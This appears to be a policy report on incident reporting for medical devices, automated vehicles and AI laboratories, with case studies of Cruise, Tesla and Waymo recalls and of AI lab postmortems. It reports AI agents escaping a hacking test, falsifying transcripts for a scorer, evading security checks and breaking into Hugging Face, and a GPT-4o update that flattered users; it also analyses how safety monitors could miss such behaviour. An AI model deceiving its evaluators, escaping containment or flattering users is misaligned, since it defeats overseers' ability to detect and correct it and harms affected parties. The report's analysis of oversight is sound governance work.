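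Even so, the public reports often don't show whether AI contributed. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that the AI may have contributed in 108 of them, or 25 percent. Another 148 had too little information to tell, so the share could be as high as 60 percent.

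*More Than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified the problems in 266 reports by where they arose. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82 percent of events. Only 7 percent involved how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to cause harm. The invented triage death, with its missing blood pressure reading, would count as a data problem. But it might never be reported, because a doctor who sees a plausible rank of 4 has no reason to suspect a malfunction.

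In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and found that a handful of products accounted for almost all the reports. They consider the reporting system inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, partly because its categories do not capture problems such as a model losing accuracy when its patients change. Manufacturers' private files may explain more than the public reports, but other hospitals and researchers cannot learn from those files. A duty to find the cause of an incident therefore helps them little if the published report omits that cause.

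### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies also have to disclose certain events to investors. Since 2023, they have had four days to report a material cyber incident on a form called an 8-K (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). The same paper, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposes a similar item for AI incidents, along with an annual discussion of AI risks.

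US company filings are currently a poor source of information about AI incidents. Researchers searched them for 307 incidents and could identify only four. The companies did not necessarily break the law, because they generally have to disclose only what would matter to an investor, and a wrongful arrest or one patient's death may be financially trivial to a very large company. For the same reason, a new AI item in these filings would probably miss many serious incidents unless it had its own threshold based on harm.

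Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes another proposal, from The Future Society, for a national database where companies would report AI incidents. The United States already tracks aviation incidents and device failures centrally.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, is a good case to check these laws against. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

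California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The statute's wording helps explain their view, since nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception, comes closer to applying. Many agents tried to falsify the transcripts they expected a scorer to read, and they evaded automated security checks. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. But a regulator would also have to find a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the company judges first because it decides whether to file a report.

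In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Whether it had to is less clear, for two reasons.

The attack may not meet the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

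The other is that the duties apply to models on the market, as The Next Web points out, and the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. A recital in the AI Act, which helps courts interpret the law, suggests that a model can be exempt if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An attack on another company does not fit that description well. About 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and that gives the AI Office a stronger argument that the duties apply. If every agent had run on the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack, but the duty to report it would have been more doubtful. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future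 ones may not be.

The EU AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August, found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches.

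In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear on how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

By the time OpenAI published its technical report in August, 15 American states had also told it to keep its documents as evidence, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena.

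### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the state and EU regimes. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face attack.

| Proposal | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the agents' first escape to the internet in May, about six weeks before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The duty would not have depended on whether OpenAI sold the model |
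| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR's team would not have needed an invitation, or OpenAI's agreement on which questions to ask |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents' actions | Hugging Face might have learned sooner who had attacked it; it first announced an unknown attacker |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had exact times and a separate record of what the computers did |
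| Pilot a safe harbour, meaning limited legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting before it understood everything |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would have checked its claim that its new monitoring would have caught the attack |

Specifying which data must be kept is probably the best place to start, because it costs far less than an independent investigation and investigators can do little without the data. Near-miss reporting could prevent the most harm, but only if staff recognise near misses. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and decided that the test could continue. If the law had required them to report near misses, they might have sent the alert to someone more senior, or they might have classified it as harmless and reported nothing.

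Compulsory investigation would also need investigators. A government would have to decide who employs them, what they can demand and what they can publish. Few people outside the AI companies currently have the skills to do the work.

### Cost, over-reporting and legal risk

Companies object first to the burden of reporting. Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft reporting template as extensive and the deadlines as short. Staff may have to fill in forms while they are trying to stop an attack. Article 73 addresses this sensibly by letting companies send an incomplete report first. Independent investigations are more expensive, as METR's work at OpenAI showed, so governments would have to reserve them for the worst cases.

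Broader duties could also produce more reports than regulators can handle. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them and turned up only four severe incidents. A rule that treated every flagged transcript as a near miss would be useless. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. For example, a regulator could require prompt reports when an agent reaches an outside system and accept monthly totals for attempts that a safeguard blocked.

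Self-incrimination is a harder problem. A candid report may show what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguard was missing. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. FDA rules offer modest protection, since they do not treat a report as an admission that the device caused the harm.

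*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes going further, with a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit, returned in stages if they report in good faith. American aviation has a tested version of a safe harbour. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

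A safe harbour that made the evidence unusable in court would leave injured people worse off, much as Horizon's defendants were without the error log. Lawmakers could instead protect the company's report and its analysis, while letting claimants obtain logs and documents that existed before the report. The company would still face claims for the harm, so some lawyers would still advise silence. Penalties for failing to report would have to be large enough to make companies report despite that advice.

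Reports can also leak, and they may contain personal data, trade secrets or descriptions of unfixed flaws. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried about attacks on the reporting systems, since a database of recent AI failures would help attackers. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, which reduces the danger but keeps other developers from reading them. Cybersecurity researchers commonly handle the same conflict by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. A regulator could do the same, as long as it sets a date for publication.

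## How have crash reports changed automated vehicles?

American carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report crashes within days since June 2021, when NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. Before that, the agency had few timely sources of crash notifications, and these varied by company, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have since changed their cars, with mixed results, after NHTSA looked into their incidents.

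### Who reports what, and how fast

The order covers Level 2 driver assistance systems and automated driving systems. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The table gives the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025.

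| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

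A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a carmaker can't avoid reporting on the grounds that Autopilot switched off just before impact. The company has five days to report, starting when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it hasn't verified. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

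NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but a company can ask it to withhold three of the most useful fields for working out a cause: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave companies one day to file a first report on a serious crash and ten days to update it. The 2025 amendment lengthened the first deadline and exempted some minor crashes, such as a slow rear-end collision that scratches a robotaxi's bumper. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel, who said the change would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected the government to repeal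 the order. The reporting requirement now runs until April 2028.

The government is also working on rules for how automated vehicles must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 60 crashes over 40 million miles and another reports 12 over 2 million. The second company reported fewer crashes, but its rate is 6 per million miles, compared with 1.5 for the first. Because 12 crashes is a small sample, the second company's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10. Even correct rates can mislead if one company drives mainly on quiet suburban roads and the other in the middle of San Francisco.

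Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about, so a carmaker whose cars send back less data would look safer. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can examine all their data, but a carmaker that sells its cars to the public may never learn of a crash. NHTSA found that Tesla received automatic crash data mainly when an airbag or a similar device had gone off, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

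According to NHTSA, companies have also sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated one, or the reverse. Even when the category is correct, the software may not have been driving. For example, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a collision involving a remote operator, which Tesla filed among its automated-driving crashes.

The reports are better suited to finding individual crashes that deserve an investigation, which is how the order itself describes their purpose.

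### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The car braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

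Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 it published the firm's report along with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Cruise had designed its software to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay still after others. Exponent found that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over. The woman's legs were in view of one camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them. The car stopped because it detected a problem with a wheel's rotation. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

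By the next morning Cruise knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew before the company's staff met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. The staff played or tried to play the full video in these meetings, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the plan was to rely on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

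The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the department can suspend permits immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and that a suspension has no set length. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension.

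In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. A recall of automated-driving software usually means a formal notice to NHTSA and a software update, and the cars may never visit a workshop. The new software was supposed to keep a car still after a crash like this one, and Cruise said the software would have done so on 2 October. As with Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, the engineers already knew which crash the software had to handle.

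Testing the fix on the road would have taken far longer. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that the new rate was below the higher estimate, one in 10 million, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without another such crash. It had driven only a few million driverless miles and never resumed driverless service for the public, so there is no real evidence from the road about whether the fix worked.

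Regulators and prosecutors penalized Cruise for what it had failed to disclose. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 and required at least two years of extra reporting on its fleet, mileage and software changes. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. A month later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding in a competitive market. The fines were trivial compared with that spending. Losing the permit was more serious, and Cruise might have shortened or avoided that loss if it had described the whole crash on the first day.

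### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It went on to review 956 crashes, many of them from reports under the new order, and published its results in April 2024. It set aside about half, because the data was insufficient or another driver was to blame, for example. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

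- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid;
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering assistance by accident.

The first group included 14 deaths. In 59 of the crashes with enough detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. These drivers had mostly stopped watching the road. NHTSA criticized Autopilot for checking too weakly whether drivers were paying attention and for being usable in too many places. Pooling reports is most clearly useful here, because 211 crashes of this kind suggest that something about the design encourages carelessness, while a single crash would look like the fault of a careless driver.

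In December 2023, before NHTSA had finished its investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The recall update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and locked drivers out of the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to respond.

NHTSA doubted that this was enough. When it closed the investigation, it opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. It cited its own tests and crashes in updated cars, and later counted 20 such crashes. It also pointed out that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

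Twenty crashes after the update aren't enough to tell whether it helped, because two million cars travel so far in a few months that some would crash even with a very good attention monitor. Investigators would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot, and how many crashes of each type occurred, before and after the update. They could learn more quickly by comparing how often drivers ignored warnings, which happens far more often than crashes and is closer to what the update was supposed to change. Only Tesla has the data for both comparisons.

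### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has filed at least eight recalls. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) counted the June 2026 recall of its fleet as the sixth, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more in November.

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Position when filed |
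|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow at an odd angle | 444 | Software updated |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole | 672 | Software and maps updated |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software updated |
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software updated |
| May 2026 | Cars could drive into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on driving in bad weather; final remedy still to come |
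| June 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones | About 4,000 | Freeway driving restricted; software still to come |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving stopped; software still to come |
| November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software updated |

The school bus recall is the best documented. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. The software included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a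 school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of its way.

Each part of this makes sense on its own, which is probably why testing missed the problem. Nothing had broken, and the priority feature hadn't caused this kind of trouble before the prediction method changed.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from putting the priority feature ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo did not decide to file a recall until December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

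The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to a letter described by The Robot Report. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five cases came after Waymo told the district that it had updated its software, though the update went out gradually and some of those cars may not have received it yet. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving when children were travelling, as the district had requested. Waymo declined because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

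NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that people break this law too.

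On the NTSB's account so far, the car in the January incident stopped correctly and sent a sensible query to a remote agent, who gave the wrong answer. The August software change therefore doesn't explain the incident, and an update to the priority feature could not have prevented it. Better training for remote agents might have, or a rule that a car waits whenever its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the agent replies.

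In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents.

That finding is damaging, but less so than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and a year has passed since the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer,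 and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. The share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally, before and after the update, would settle whether the fix worked, but Waymo's recall report doesn't include it.

### Freeways and floods

Waymo's freeway recalls are stronger evidence that a remedy can fail. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides in several cities because of how its cars handled construction zones. Its June recall followed 13 incidents, including some in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA recorded the planned remedy as software that would detect and avoid entering construction zones.

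Incidents began again after Waymo resumed freeway rides. Rivers reports 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix and Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

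Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude remedy, but it is easy to verify that it works, because a car that never joins a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Partial limits are less dependable. NHTSA recorded that all cars in the flooding recall had new weather restrictions and maps by 20 April 2026. A month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

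The freeway ban was also milder than the response Cruise received, since Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. California had updated its rules in April 2026, giving the DMV new enforcement tools and a larger role in collecting data, according to a California State Assembly background paper (2026).

### What mandatory reporting made possible

The order gives NHTSA early notice of crashes and a legal basis for punishing companies that leave out information. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The order was also the basis for the agency's case against Cruise, because a company can be fined for an incomplete report under the order but may break no rule by leaving information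 out of a voluntary one.

The order covers only crashes, but most of Waymo's recent recalls concern behaviour that caused no crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt for the school bus investigation. The evidence from Austin came from a school district whose buses carry cameras. In a city without them, the same problem might have gone unnoticed. A low crash rate would not have revealed it either. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if they also drive past stopped school buses.

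Robotaxis also get in the way of emergency crews, usually without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of this in July 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that the agency gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions. If companies had been required to report specific near misses, such as any entry into an emergency scene or any illegal passing of a school bus, regulators would have learned of these cases sooner.

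One criticism of the system is that it rewards narrow fixes. A recall report describes a defect and a remedy, so a company can comply by correcting only that defect. Waymo removed one reason its cars were illegally passing school buses, but they continued to pass them. The best defence of narrow fixes is that they are fast. Waymo updated its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first case, which nobody could do with human drivers, and waiting for a complete solution would have left children at greater risk. The weakness is in how regulators and companies decide that a problem is over. Waymo treated the bus problem as solved once every car had the new software. It would have been safer to keep the recall open until the cars had gone, say, a full school term without illegally passing a bus.

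The other criticism is that public reports encourage companies to disclose as little as they can. Carmakers have the same legal reasons for caution as other companies that report incidents, and if NHTSA agrees to withhold a narrative, engineers elsewhere may learn nothing from it. Cruise's omissions may have delayed the DMV's response, and the company kept its California permits for another three weeks. Regulators could check a company's account more easily if they received the raw video and logs with the first report on any serious injury. Even if Cruise's staff had still said nothing about the dragging, officials could have seen it by watching the full recording.

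NHTSA may eventually have better measures of safety than crash counts. In a planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency intends to develop repeatable tests of how automated vehicles drive, along with metrics to predict and track their safety. Those metrics would need to include miles driven and, for problems like Waymo's, how many school buses and closed lanes the cars encountered.

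## How have incidents changed the practice of AI laboratories?

AI laboratories face no reporting duty as broad as the one NHTSA imposes on carmakers, so outsiders learn about most incidents from reviews the companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several since 2025. In most cases, the company fixed the stage of its work that had failed, but the next incident began at a stage the fix did not cover.

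### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

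OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this addition and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

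The update's scores on standard sets of questions looked good in OpenAI's pre-launch tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no data to support this because none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

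The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because a model that had learned to please people would pass it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process, planned to try some updates with volunteers before launch, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

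OpenAI's review describes no outside check, and outsiders had little evidence to examine. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them. The comparison could reveal a change in the model's instructions, but not what had happened in training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged flattery.

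The new launch rule is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it works because they never see the launches that OpenAI blocks. Testers' doubts will also sometimes be mistaken. OpenAI could find out how much weight to give these doubts by recording them before every launch and comparing them with what users later report.

### Three faults in one month

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's 2025 review of the infrastructure that runs its models, explains why Claude's answers became worse for some users in August and early September.

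| Fault | Started | Effect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | From 4 September |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 4 to 12 September |

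The third fault shows how a repair can expose another bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. That bug's behavior depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe it could make it disappear.

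Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month, partly because its tests were too noisy. Suppose engineers had sent 1,000 test questions through the live service, and Claude normally answered 80 percent correctly. In early August, when 0.8 percent of questions were misrouted, the score would have fallen by about 0.6 points even if every misrouted question had failed, and chance alone moves such a score by more than a point. When misrouting peaked at 16 percent in late August, the score would have fallen by about 13 points. Continuous testing would probably have caught the fault at the end of August but not at the beginning.

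Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Storing the conversations for longer would not have helped, because the engineers lacked permission to read them.

The company kept those limits, promised better tools for investigating the problems that users report, and asked users to keep reporting them. Relying on user reports protects privacy, but it mostly catches faults that are easy to see. A user who finds Thai script in an English answer will probably report it, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may never realise it is wrong.

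Anthropic also developed more sensitive tests, decided to run them continuously on its live systems, and replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one. The compiler's developers worked with Anthropic on a fix, but the review mentions no outside check of the diagnosis as a whole.

### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' reasoning when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not cover the evaluations where the attack began. A rule about launches, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, could not have helped either, because the main model involved was never meant for release.

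OpenAI published its plan on 26 August. Much of it was still unfinished.

| Measure | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor reasoning text in all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity | A goal |
| Pause the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff |
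| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert | In development |
| Halt evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of work | In development |
| Define which behaviours staff must escalate, and how severe each is | In development |
| Define who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart | To be set out in a new protocol |

The pause rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. In June, responders traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. The rule still might not have stopped the test, because the responders could have attributed the alert to ordinary test behaviour and classified it as false, or as not severe enough for the rule to apply. The rule's effect therefore depends as much on how severity is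 defined as on the 30 minutes.

OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It is expanding its use of training rewards for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffold, and the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that OpenAI's existing protections would have helped a great deal, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

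The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture in its technical report. The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and it is still reviewing them. But its plan describes how staff should decide next time without explaining why the on-call staff's decision in June seemed reasonable to them.

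OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group oversees whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI put the plan through its own governance process. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to terms that did not include assessing the plan.

### Would the new monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is useful evidence that the agents' reasoning contained detectable signs of trouble, but much weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident.

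During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to make them, which makes the result weaker evidence. Uber and Cruise made similar claims about their repaired cars, and those claims have the same weakness.

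The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 50,000 agent tasks a day, and its monitor raises a severe alert on one in every 1,000 harmless tasks. Staff would receive about 50 false alerts a day, or one every 29 minutes, and each could take up to half an hour to resolve. They would soon expect alerts to be false, and a real one might get the same response as the alert in June.

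An early alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had received warnings in May and June without stopping the tests. Its claim is about detection, though the earlier failures were mainly in the response. An early alert could also have come after the agents left the sealed environment. They had regained internet access by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so an alert on 9 or 10 July would still have met OpenAI's description.

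Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may also be harder to monitor, because their reasoning text reveals less, although the system examines actions too.

A better test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen. One team could stage several kinds of attacks and hide them among ordinary tasks, while another responded to the alerts without knowing which tasks contained attacks. OpenAI could then publish how many attacks the monitor caught, how many false alarms it raised and how often staff paused the right task. OpenAI already plans to test its controls regularly with automated probes, so it may soon have some of this data.

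### Anthropic's measures of 31 August

Anthropic's four intrusions happened in tests that an outside organisation ran for it. The company had spent the spring strengthening its own security and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to that and related work, but it concedes that these efforts overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as the single layer of defence for those tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures of the models.

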